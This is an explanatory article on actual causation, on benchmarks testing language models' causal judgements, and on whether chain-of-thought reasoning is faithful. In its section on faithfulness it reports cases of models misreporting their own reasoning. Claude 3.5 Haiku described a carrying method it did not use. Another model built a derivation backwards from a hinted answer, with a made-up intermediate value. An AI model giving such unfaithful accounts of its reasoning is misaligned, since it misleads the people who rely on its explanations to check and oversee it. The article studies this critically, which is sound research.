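# How Large Language Models Judge Actual Causation, and Whether Their Stated Reasoning Is Faithful

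## Actual causation, stated reasoning and shortcuts

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and another that it caused. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over how to recognise it, and psychologists have studied how ordinary people do. More recently, computer scientists have turned the psychologists' questions into tests for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can answer these questions with a yes or no and some written reasoning. It is harder to check whether the reasoning led to the answer than whether the answer is correct.

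A typical question about actual causation follows a short story, such as this one from the 1,093 test items that Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) put to language models in *AC-REASON*. Janet works in a factory's maintenance department, and her job is to oil the machines. Kate works in human resources. She also knows how to oil the machines, but she has no duty to do it when Janet fails to. One day Janet forgets to oil an important machine. Kate notices but doesn't oil it either. A few days later the machine breaks down. Did Kate's not oiling the machine cause it to break? The answer Zhang, Cong and colleagues work out is yes.

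The question is about one machine, one breakdown and Kate's failure to oil the machine. Whether machines in general break down when nobody oils them is a question about type causation, a general causal relation between kinds of event, such as smoking and lung cancer. An engineer could answer that question without knowing about Kate, but the answer would not settle her case, because the factory's accountant did not oil the machine either, and hardly anyone would say that the accountant broke it.

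Actual and type causation can each occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of someone who reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet, although reaching for cigarettes does not generally stain carpets. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, but nobody has ever done it, so it has not caused any particular death. Philosophers often call actual causation "token causation", where "token" means a single instance, not the tokens of text discussed below.

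### Blame, law and finding what went wrong

Blaming someone for a harm usually presupposes that they caused it, and courts have to decide such cases even if philosophers have not agreed on a theory of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, lawyers in the Anglo-American tradition conventionally ask two questions. They ask whether the defendant's act was a cause in fact, meaning that the victim would not have come to the same harm without it, and whether it was a proximate cause, meaning that the link between the act and the harm is close enough to count. In one English case, a man stabbed a woman, who refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die. She would not have died without the stabbing, so it was clearly a cause in fact, and the difficulty is deciding whether it was also a proximate cause.

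Courts usually don't hold people liable for failing to prevent a harm, even when the harm would not have happened if they had acted. They make exceptions, such as for people who had undertaken to prevent it. Under that rule, Kate would probably not be liable, but Janet might be.

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web or running code. When a run fails, finding out which step was responsible is also a question of actual causation. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, replace one step with a corrected version, redo everything after it and check whether the run now succeeds. They try three replacements for each step and count the step as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a variant that resamples the step from the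 same agent and measures how much the distribution of outcomes changes.

The 42.7% needs some care because Bonagiri and colleagues could re-execute the run only for coding tasks, and relied on a predicted outcome for the other three kinds. The method also has Kate's problem built in. If an early step goes wrong and a later step could have caught the mistake but did not, correcting either one makes the run succeed, so both count as responsible.

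### Causal models and interventions

To say anything exact about such cases one needs a causal model: a set of variables with equations saying how each depends on the others. For the factory story, let J be 1 if Janet oils the machine and 0 if she does not, and let K be the same for Kate. Let O be 1 if the machine has oil, and B be 1 if it breaks down. Two equations will do:

O = max(J, K)

B = 1 − O

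In this simplified model, the machine has oil if either woman oils it, and it breaks down exactly when it has none. J and K have no equations. Their values come from the story, where both are 0, so O = 0 and B = 1.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) represents this by replacing that variable's equation with the new value. Suppose a visiting mechanic oils the machine. Replacing O = max(J, K) with O = 1 changes B to 0. J and K stay at 0 because an intervention affects only variables that depend on the one it sets, and whether Janet remembered doesn't depend on the mechanic. In ordinary algebra, one could infer from O = 1 that one of the women had oiled the machine, but that inference fails here because the equation linking O to J and K has been replaced.

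If we instead set K to 1, so that Kate oils the machine, it does not break, which is a good reason to call her omission a cause. But setting J to 1 has the same result. Kate and Janet have the same role in the equations, which do not represent the fact that oiling was Janet's job. Deciding what actually caused the breakdown therefore requires more than a causal model. It also requires a criterion that takes account of what happened. The obvious criterion, that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. The formal definitions of necessary, sufficient and Halpern–Pearl causes are different attempts at such a criterion.

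The choice of variables also matters. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that two closely related models can lead to different conclusions about whether one event caused another. They count this in favour of their approach, because people in court argue about such differences. For example, a model without the variable K cannot make Kate a cause of anything, so Janet's lawyer would want the model to include K.

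### What a language model does when it reasons in writing

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) argue in *CausalFlip* that this matters for causal questions because training reinforces any pattern that makes the next token easier to predict. A pattern in the wording can help prediction as much as a correct account of what depends on what.

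Chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A user can get it by asking the model to think step by step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes out Pythagoras' theorem, gets 13 cm for the third side and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, an early example, write such text without being told to, because their developers used rewards in training to produce this behaviour. Their chains of thought are often long and include checks and corrections.

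Write x for the question, s for the reasoning and y for the answer. Wang and colleagues then express the process as

p(s, y | x) = p(s | x) × p(y | x, s).

The last factor is the probability of the answer given both the reasoning s and the question. The answer can therefore depend directly on the question as well as on the reasoning, and the formula holds even for a model whose answer does not depend on s.

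### Correct, plausible and faithful

Here is an invented answer to the question about Kate: "Kate saw that the machine had no oil and knew how to add some. If she had, it would not have broken down. So yes, her not oiling it was a cause."

The verdict is right, judged by the answer that Zhang and colleagues give. The explanation is also sound, meaning that its statements fit the story and support the conclusion. It describes the intervention on K in words. But rereading the answer cannot show whether the explanation produced the verdict.

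Training could have left the model with a habit of answering yes when the question names the last person to appear in the story, and no otherwise. In that case, the habit fixed the yes before the model wrote anything, because Kate appears last, and the sentences about oil followed because similar sentences usually accompany a yes. Changing the story could test this. In the new version, a mechanic oils the machine an hour after Kate walks past, the machine breaks a few days later because of a cracked gear, and Kate is still the last person named. Kate's omission now makes no difference, so a model that works out what would have happened if Kate had acted will switch to no. A model with the habit will still answer yes, and may well write an equally smooth explanation.

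Something similar has turned up in arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes sums such as 36 + 59. The model combined a rough lookup (something near 36 plus something near 60) with a separate calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying. The answer was correct and the method it described is valid, but the description left out the lookup.

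The model gave that account afterwards, on request, so the case is weaker evidence about chain of thought, which comes before the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case that does involve chain of thought, in which they gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4, but the trace of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

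In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the now common distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process behind the model's output. They also argued that human judges cannot score faithfulness, since anyone who understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. An answer key cannot measure faithfulness either, because wrong outputs also have explanations. So faithfulness cannot be tested by comparing a model's reasoning with the steps an expert wrote for the same story, since a good match shows only that the reasoning is sound, not that the model used it.

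The remaining option is to intervene on the reasoning itself. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) argues, for simple chains of three expressions, that even a perfectly consistent chain might be an explanation after the fact, so one has to change the middle expression and see whether the last one changes with it. *Lie to Me* (2026) lists interventions that earlier researchers tried on Claude models, such as cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it and inserting mistakes.

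Whether an explanation produced a verdict is therefore itself a question about actual causation, and it raises the usual problem of backup causes. If a shortcut would have given the same answer, corrupting the reasoning may leave the answer unchanged even though the reasoning originally produced it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes every available test as a proxy that rests on its own assumptions, and conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

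Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must leave out no critical influence, and it must be sound. The soundness condition fits poorly with the others, as they partly concede, because a model can itself reason badly. It seems better to leave soundness out. Suppose a model writes that only someone with a duty to act can cause harm by not acting, concludes that Kate caused nothing, and actually reached its verdict that way. Its stated reasoning is faithful, even though the principle is doubtful and the verdict disagrees with the answer key. Faithfulness also does not require a transcript of every internal operation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task.

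### Why a shortcut can pass the test

Answering yes for whoever appears last is a shortcut, because it often gives the right answer without the reasoning the question calls for. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

Suppose a test has 100 stories with two people in each, and the last-person rule agrees with the answer key in 70 of them. A model that follows only the rule scores 70%. If we reverse the order in which the two people appear in every story, without changing the events, the correct answers stay the same but the rule's answers all change, so the model's score falls to 30%. A model that works from the events keeps its original score. Scores on the original test could not separate the two models, because the rule usually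 gave the right answer there.

Wang and colleagues build the change into their test by pairing questions that use similar words but have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and the second is whether the monsoon season will increase both (yes). They train a model on one question from each pair and test it on the other, so a model that has only learned to associate these words with "no" will get the other question wrong. They also add pairs with the same phrasing but reversed answers, so that the form of a question doesn't reveal its answer. These questions are about type causation, but the same design would work for stories about Kate.

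Taking a shortcut and giving unfaithful reasoning are separate faults. A model could take a shortcut and report it faithfully by writing "Kate appears last, so yes", but that reasoning would be useless for judging causation. The lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic is a shortcut only in a loose sense, since nothing in the case suggests that it fails on other sums.

### From psychologists' stories to a claim about faithfulness

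Psychologists wrote stories like the one about Janet and Kate to find out why people call one event a cause and not another. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, reuses some of these stories as yes-or-no questions, and 187 of the questions went into BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of its more difficult tasks. Zhang and colleagues kept 133 of those, made 30 more by asking about a different event in the same story, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new stories modelled on the old ones to bring the total to 1,093.

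They also annotated the intermediate judgements that each story calls for, such as whether an event was necessary for the outcome, and used these to examine how models reached their verdicts. In the May 2025 version, they conclude that only three of the models they analysed reason faithfully: Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-4o. GPT-4 was the most accurate model, but they judged that it tended to exploit shortcuts. The revised version, retitled *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, gives a different list. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

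## Necessary and sufficient causes, and whether models recognise them

An event is a but-for cause, or necessary cause, of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This but-for test is the simplest test for a cause. Kate's and Janet's failures to oil the machine both pass it.

The test only works once someone has said exactly what the outcome is. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a set of harder replacements for the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, include a question about a tank that receives one drop of a reagent at each interval until it overflows. Was the last drop necessary? Without it the tank would not have overflowed at that moment. But if the drops kept coming, the next one would have made it overflow slightly later. So the last drop was necessary for the overflow at that moment, and not for the tank's overflowing sooner or later. (A murderer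 could point out that the victim would have died one day anyway.)

A sufficient cause is an event that brings about the outcome however the other events in the story turn out. Each woman's omission was necessary for the breakdown, but neither was sufficient by itself, because the machine would have kept running if the other woman had oiled it. The two omissions together were sufficient. In the simple model, either woman could have kept the machine running by herself, so Kate's oiling it would have been sufficient, but not necessary, to keep it running.

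The revised version of Zhang and colleagues' study, *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, makes this exact. Call any complete setting of the facts that the equations take as given a context. In the factory, a context says whether Janet and Kate each oil the machine. An event, or a group of events, is then a sufficient cause if it meets four conditions:

- It happened, and so did the outcome.
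- At least some part of it belongs to a Halpern–Pearl cause, roughly an event on which the outcome depends once one holds certain other facts as they actually were.
- Setting it to its actual value produces the outcome in every context.
- No smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

The requirement about Halpern–Pearl causes excludes irrelevant events. If the machine has a cracked gear and breaks in every context, it also breaks in every context in which the accountant sneezes, so without that requirement the sneeze would count as sufficient. Every but-for cause is also a Halpern–Pearl cause, but some Halpern–Pearl causes are not but-for causes, because a backup would have produced the outcome without them.

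### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Often one doesn't know all the relevant facts, or wants to describe many cases at once. In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two probabilities for this purpose, which González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, later applied to language models. For a possible cause X and effect Y, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are:

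PN = P(Y would be false without X, given that X and Y occurred)

PS = P(Y would be true with X, given that neither occurred)

Suppose a lamp lights exactly when someone presses a switch (A) and the power is on (B). A and B are independent, and P(B) = 0.8. Whenever someone pressed the switch and the lamp lit, it would have stayed dark without the press, so A's probability of necessity (PN) is 1. When nobody pressed the switch, the lamp was dark whether or not the power was on. The power was therefore on in 80% of these cases, and in those a press would have lit the lamp, so A's probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.8.

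The probability of sufficiency (PS) of a cause depends on how often the other conditions needed for the effect are present. If someone presses the switch on only a tenth of occasions, the PS of having the power on is 0.1, even though the power and the press are equally necessary for the lamp to light.

Authors use "sufficient" in both senses. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, pressing the switch is not sufficient, because the power is off in at least one context. Raising P(B) to 0.999 raises Pearl's PS to 0.999, but pressing the switch is still not sufficient by Zhang and colleagues' definition. The PS also concerns occasions when the lamp stayed dark, whereas a question about actual causation concerns an occasion when it lit. A model's results on one sense of sufficiency therefore don't carry over to the other.

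Nobody can observe what would have happened in a case that went differently. But if X never prevents Y, two formulas recover both probabilities from things one can measure:

PN = [P(Y) − P(Y | do(not X))] / P(X and Y)

PS = [P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y)] / P(neither X nor Y)

Here P(Y | do(X)) is how often Y would occur if someone intervened to make X true in every case. If people press the switch half the time, the lamp lights 40% of the time. The formulas then give PN = (0.4 − 0)/0.4 = 1 and PS = (0.8 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.8, as before.

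### Asking models outright

The direct way to test a model is to tell it a story and ask whether an event was necessary or sufficient for the outcome. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues did this in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models: Opening a New Frontier for Causality* (2023), using vignettes, the short stories that psychologists write for experiments. González and Nori cite that work as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are effective at causal tasks, but they also cite studies in which such models fail unpredictably.

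Kazemi and colleagues used improved versions of those vignettes in their 200-question causal task, part of which tests whether models can reason about necessary and sufficient causes. Sufficiency should be harder to judge than necessity, because judging necessity requires changing only one fact, while judging sufficiency requires considering all the ways the other facts could have been different.

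On the full causal task, which also includes questions about everyday causal judgement, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 54.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.5%. Guessing would score 38%. Training models to reason at length therefore brought no visible gain here, although on a task of counting objects in a long list, o3-mini scored 90% and GPT-4o scored 6.5%. The scores are low partly because Kazemi and colleagues kept making each task harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. Some questions, like the one about the tank, may also be difficult because the verdict depends on how one describes the outcome.

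*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) had models compute the probability of necessity and rated the task "very hard" to understand, on a scale based on the models' performance.

### Working out PN and PS from a model's answers

González and Nori ask the model plain questions, some about the facts and some about an altered version of them, without mentioning necessity. They then compute the PN and PS that the answers imply.

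In one of their problems, the model must decide whether a number from 1 to 400 is divisible by 6, with divisibility by 3 as the cause. The factual question is, for example, whether 6 divides 10. The counterfactual prompt repeats the question but has the model imagine that 10 has 3 as a prime factor in addition to its existing ones. The correct answer changes from no to yes.

Counting gives the true values of PN and PS. There are 66 numbers in the range that are divisible by 6, and none of them would be divisible by 6 without the factor of 3, so PN = 1. Of the 267 numbers that are not divisible by 3, 134 are even and would become divisible by 6 if they gained a factor of 3, so PS = 134/267, or about 0.50.

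González and Nori put each question ten times to GPT-2 (released in 2019), GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 (both 2023). They resampled the answers to get 500 estimates of PN and PS for each model. Their overlap measure is the share of these estimates that fall within a chosen distance of the true value. A model whose answers are always right scores 1, however small the chosen distance is.

GPT-4's answers on divisibility implied a probability of necessity of 0.984 and a probability of sufficiency of 0.505, both very close to the true values. GPT-3.5-turbo was almost always right when asked directly whether 6 divides a number, but it got more than a quarter of the counterfactual questions wrong. No model's estimates matched both true values on either of two other problems, one about whether the sum of three numbers is even and the other about whether party guests are happy with their candies.

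The gap between GPT-3.5-turbo's factual and counterfactual answers is solid evidence that a model can know the facts without being able to reason consistently about changes to them. The PN and PS estimates are less solid, because the formula magnifies small errors. When González and Nori randomly flipped 5% of the correct counterfactual answers, the estimated PN on divisibility fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. Flipping 20% produced negative probabilities. They treat this sensitivity as a reason to report PN and PS as well as error rates.

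But most of the drop comes from the formula's arithmetic. Only 16.5% of the numbers are divisible by 6. If the model wrongly answers yes for 5% of the numbers without a factor of 3, the formula gives (0.165 − 0.05)/0.165, or about 0.70. If PN were calculated by going through the 66 multiples of 6 one at a time, the same error rate would lower it only to 0.95.

The problem about sums is worse because the formula, which assumes that the cause never prevents the effect, doesn't apply to it. If two of the numbers add up to an even number, making the third one odd makes the total odd, but if they add up to an odd number, it makes the total even. Changing whether one number is odd always changes whether the total is odd, so PN and PS are both 1, but the formula gives 0 for both. It is hard to interpret the finding that GPT-2, much the weakest of the three models, had an accurate PN on this problem.

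All the prompts also told the models to be as concise as possible, so the experiment provides little evidence about what GPT-4 could have done with a chain of thought.

### Scoring each case separately

*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, including González and Nori, 2024) replaces the comparison of averages with one of three labels for each case. X was necessary if both X and Y happened and Y would not have happened without X. X was not necessary if both happened and Y would have happened anyway. If X or Y did not happen, necessity does not apply. A model's answers to the factual and counterfactual questions imply a label for each case, and the necessity inconsistency rate is the share of cases in which that label is wrong. The sufficiency inconsistency rate works the same way for cases where neither X nor Y happened.

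The advantage of the inconsistency rate is that errors can't cancel out, as they can in an estimate of the probability of necessity (PN). Suppose X and Y both happened in 100 cases, and X was necessary for Y in 50 of them. If a model mislabels 20 of the necessary cases and 20 of the others, its answers imply a PN of 0.5, which is correct, but its inconsistency rate is 40%.

Separate error rates for factual and counterfactual questions also don't show how often a model answers both correctly for the same case. When X and Y both happened, a model must do this to identify X as a necessary cause of Y. A model could answer half of each kind correctly but never both for the same case, and it would then never identify a necessary cause.

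Hüyük and colleagues used these measures to test whether training helps Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024. They began with a puzzle about four people who each get between 1 and 12 candies. Anna is happy with at least 4 and Bill with at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10. The factual question is whether Dave is happy. The counterfactual question is whether he would be happy if Anna were happy, or not happy, regardless of how many candies she got.

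Dave's own candies can make him happy even if Anna isn't, so her happiness is not always necessary for his. Under the puzzle's rules, her happiness has a probability of necessity of 7/11 (about 0.64) and a probability of sufficiency of 7/12 (about 0.58). Hüyük and colleagues describe it as more sufficient than necessary, although its probability of necessity is higher, and report only the sufficiency rate for that reason.

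The researchers compared three kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of its own answers, with the correct one marked as better. Their new method, causal consistency feedback, samples answers to the factual and counterfactual questions together and marks the combination with more correct causal labels as better.

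Training on only factual or only counterfactual questions made the model better at that type of question, but did not reduce the sufficiency inconsistency rate. Causal consistency feedback was the only method that substantially reduced all three error measures.

A model might have learned only this one puzzle, so Hüyük and colleagues also tested relationships not shown in training, in a simplified breast cancer treatment guideline, a method for finding faults in power lines and a school mathematics problem. The table gives the average inconsistency rate across these problems divided by the untrained model's rate, so figures above 1 mean that training increased inconsistency.

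| Shown in training | Tested on | Imitation, facts only | Imitation, facts and counterfactuals | Preferences, facts and counterfactuals | Causal consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested relationship | The same | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Same cause, another effect | A new effect | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| Same effect, another cause | A new cause | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
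| A→B and B→C | A→C | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| A→C and A→B | B→C | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| A→C and B→C | A→B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Counterfactual examples roughly halved the inconsistency rate on relationships the model had practised, and helped it combine two practised links into a longer one. But when the test kept the cause and changed the effect, every method made the model worse, and causal consistency feedback nearly doubled its inconsistency. When the test kept the effect, training on facts alone brought the rate down to 0.49, so most of the gain there probably comes from practice at the factual question, which stays the same. The new method has lower error and inconsistency than the untrained model in most settings, as Hüyük and colleagues conclude, but it beats both simpler methods that use counterfactuals in only two of the six rows.

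*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later study with two of the same authors, uses a test that needs no answer key. A model answers a question, answers it again after a change to the premises, and answers it a third time after a further change restores the original premises. The first and third answers should agree. Lin and colleagues tested six small open models from Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen families. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most of the models were accurate more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to memorised answers. On questions about short computer programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy.

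A model that ignored both changes would give the same answer three times and get full marks on this measure. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a related risk when they use consistency as a reward in training. The model has access to its first answer while writing the third, and may learn to repeat it.

### CounterBench and newer models

Familiar subject matter makes these tests harder to interpret because a model may have already learned the answer. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 were 90% to 100% accurate at judging whether one thing was a cause of another when the prompt agreed with what they had learned in training. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) prevents models from relying on learned answers by giving events made-up names such as "Ziklo".

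CounterBench has 1,200 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to half of them is yes. A basic question states that X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on through V5, which causes Y. It then asks whether Y would occur if X did not. The letters here replace the benchmark's invented names. This is the but-for test applied to a chain of seven events. Other questions change two events at once, add one supposition on top of another, report an observation, or include an earlier event that influences X.

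Chen and colleagues tested ten models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They compared their own method, CoIn, with a plain prompt and with CausalCoT, an existing prompt that has the model extract the causal graph and formalise the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

| Model | Plain prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |
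| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.8 | 64.2 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |

With a plain prompt, most models did no better than chance. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, which guarantees 50% when half the correct answers are yes, so chance-level scores don't necessarily mean that the models were guessing. The wording may partly explain the low scores. In ordinary English, "X causes V1" allows for other causes of V1, which makes it impossible to tell whether Y would occur without X, but the answer key assumes that the listed causes are the only ones.

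CoIn has the model follow a fixed procedure. The model writes down the causal links and the given values, works out what the observed facts imply about the background conditions, and replaces the equation for the event that the question changes. It then computes each later event in turn until it reaches Y, and finally checks that every value in the chain fits its equation. The procedure targets the step where models most often failed. Chen and colleagues found that 86% of models' errors with CausalCoT were mistakes in working out the consequences, and only 12% came from getting the causal links wrong.

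Chen and colleagues conclude that CausalCoT does not significantly help, but their own results show gains of more than 20 points for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The better models of 2024 could evidently work through these questions when prompted to write out the steps. CoIn's higher scores show that these models could follow a procedure they were given, but not that they could choose the right one themselves.

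*The Illusion of What If* (2026) graded six newer models on their long, open-ended answers to "what if" questions. GPT-5.5 ranked first and Claude Opus 4.7 second on both of the study's measures, but all six models were far from perfect. The grades reflect how well an answer traces the many consequences of a changed premise, which is a much broader task than recognising a necessary cause.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues returned to CounterBench in October 2026 to test several leading models, which all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. These scores alone don't show that the models can't apply the but-for test, because the prompt and the ambiguity of "causes" may each explain much of the result. GPT-4o, a much older model, also scored close to 50% with a plain prompt but reached 89.4% when CoIn guided it through the steps.

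Clarke and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. It learned from superficial features of the questions in CLadder, an older causal test, and scored 79.1% on CounterBench without any representation of what causes what. A model can therefore score this well from the questions' wording alone. GPT-4o scored below that level with CausalCoT (75.8%) and above it with CoIn (89.4%).

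## The Halpern–Pearl definition and cases with backup causes

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if hers had missed. Almost anyone would call Suzy's throw the cause, but it fails the but-for test because the bottle would have shattered without it. Billy's throw fails too, so neither throw counts as a cause under the test.

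This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and a backup that would otherwise have produced it does not take effect. *Causes and Explanations* gives a legal example in which two fires advance on a house. If fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives, many juries would call A the actual cause, even if B was certain to destroy the house otherwise.

One repair is to check whether the bottle's fate would depend on Suzy's throw if Billy were out of the way. A good definition has to allow this check but block the same one for Billy, whose throw would also pass if Suzy were out of the way. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) replaced it with a simpler version, which Zhang and colleagues use.

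### The three conditions

Let M be a causal model and u a context. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context, and [X ← x′] φ means that φ would be true if an intervention set X to x′. X can be one variable or several. Then X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1, occurrence:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the outcome both happened.
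- **AC2, dependence:** there is a set W of other variables, with actual values w\*, and an alternative setting x′, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ. If X had been different and the variables in W had kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened.
- **AC3, minimality:** no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause.

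AC2 is the but-for test, except that while changing X we may hold other variables fixed, even where the equations would have changed them. We may hold them only at the values they actually had.

It takes two lines to prove that every but-for cause qualifies:

1. If X = x is a but-for cause of φ, both happened (AC1), and some x′ gives [X ← x′] ¬φ, which is AC2 with W empty.
2. X is a single event, so its only smaller part is no event at all, and changing nothing leaves φ true (AC3).

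So Kate's and Janet's failures to oil the machine are both Halpern–Pearl causes of the breakdown.

### Running it on the rock throwers

Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and let BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The simplest model has one equation, BS = max(ST, BT). It treats the two children identically, so no definition could use it to tell them apart. Halpern and Pearl therefore add SH, for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, and BH, for Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact:

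SH = ST

BH = BT × (1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

The table shows what actually happened and three alternatives.

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails because Billy's rock hits the bottle if she doesn't throw. In the third row, W contains only BH. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so we may hold BH at 0, and the bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw. Her throw therefore meets AC2 and is a cause.

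Billy's throw fails AC2. When we set BT to 0, the bottle shatters whichever of the actual values ST = 1, SH = 1 and BH = 0 we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits it. Billy's throw is not part of a larger cause either. Cancelling both throws would save the bottle, but Suzy's throw passes AC2 by itself, so AC3 rules out the pair.

Halpern allows only actual values because people defend blaming Suzy by pointing out that her rock actually hit the bottle and Billy's did not.

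### Two fires at once

Now suppose that the two fires reach the house together, and that either would have burned it down. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more events each suffice for the outcome and all take effect. The equation is H = max(A, B), and both fires have the value 1. If we set A to 0, the house still burns, even if we hold B at its actual value of 1. The same is true if we swap A and B. The house survives only if we set both to 0. The pair of fires is therefore the cause, and each fire is only part of it.

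If it took both fires to burn the house, each would be a but-for cause and so a cause by itself. The 2015 definition thus distinguishes cases where either fire was enough from cases where both were necessary. However, in the first case it denies that fire A caused the damage, which sounds odd. Halpern accepts that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under his definition.

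The 2001 and 2005 versions count each fire as a cause. They allow W to take values it did not actually have, so we can suppose that fire B never started, and then whether the house burns depends on fire A. This alone would also make Billy's throw a cause, so both versions add a further condition. With the candidate cause in place and W changed, the outcome must still happen when we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and BH returns to its actual value of 0.

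Each revision followed a counterexample. In one, a man loads a second man's gun, but the second man never fires it, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. The 2001 version counts loading the unfired gun as a cause of the death, because it lets us suppose that the second man fired and the third did not. The 2005 version also requires that the outcome still happen when we make only some of those changes. If the third man doesn't shoot and the second still doesn't, the prisoner lives, so loading the gun is not a cause under this version.

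In another, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has changed their mind and never adds the poison. The table compares the verdicts Halpern reports for the three versions.

| Candidate cause | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| One of two events that each suffice | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
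| Loading the gun that nobody fires | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Antidote in unpoisoned coffee, for the drinker's survival | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| A vote for the runner-up in a 17–2–0 election, for the winner's victory | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

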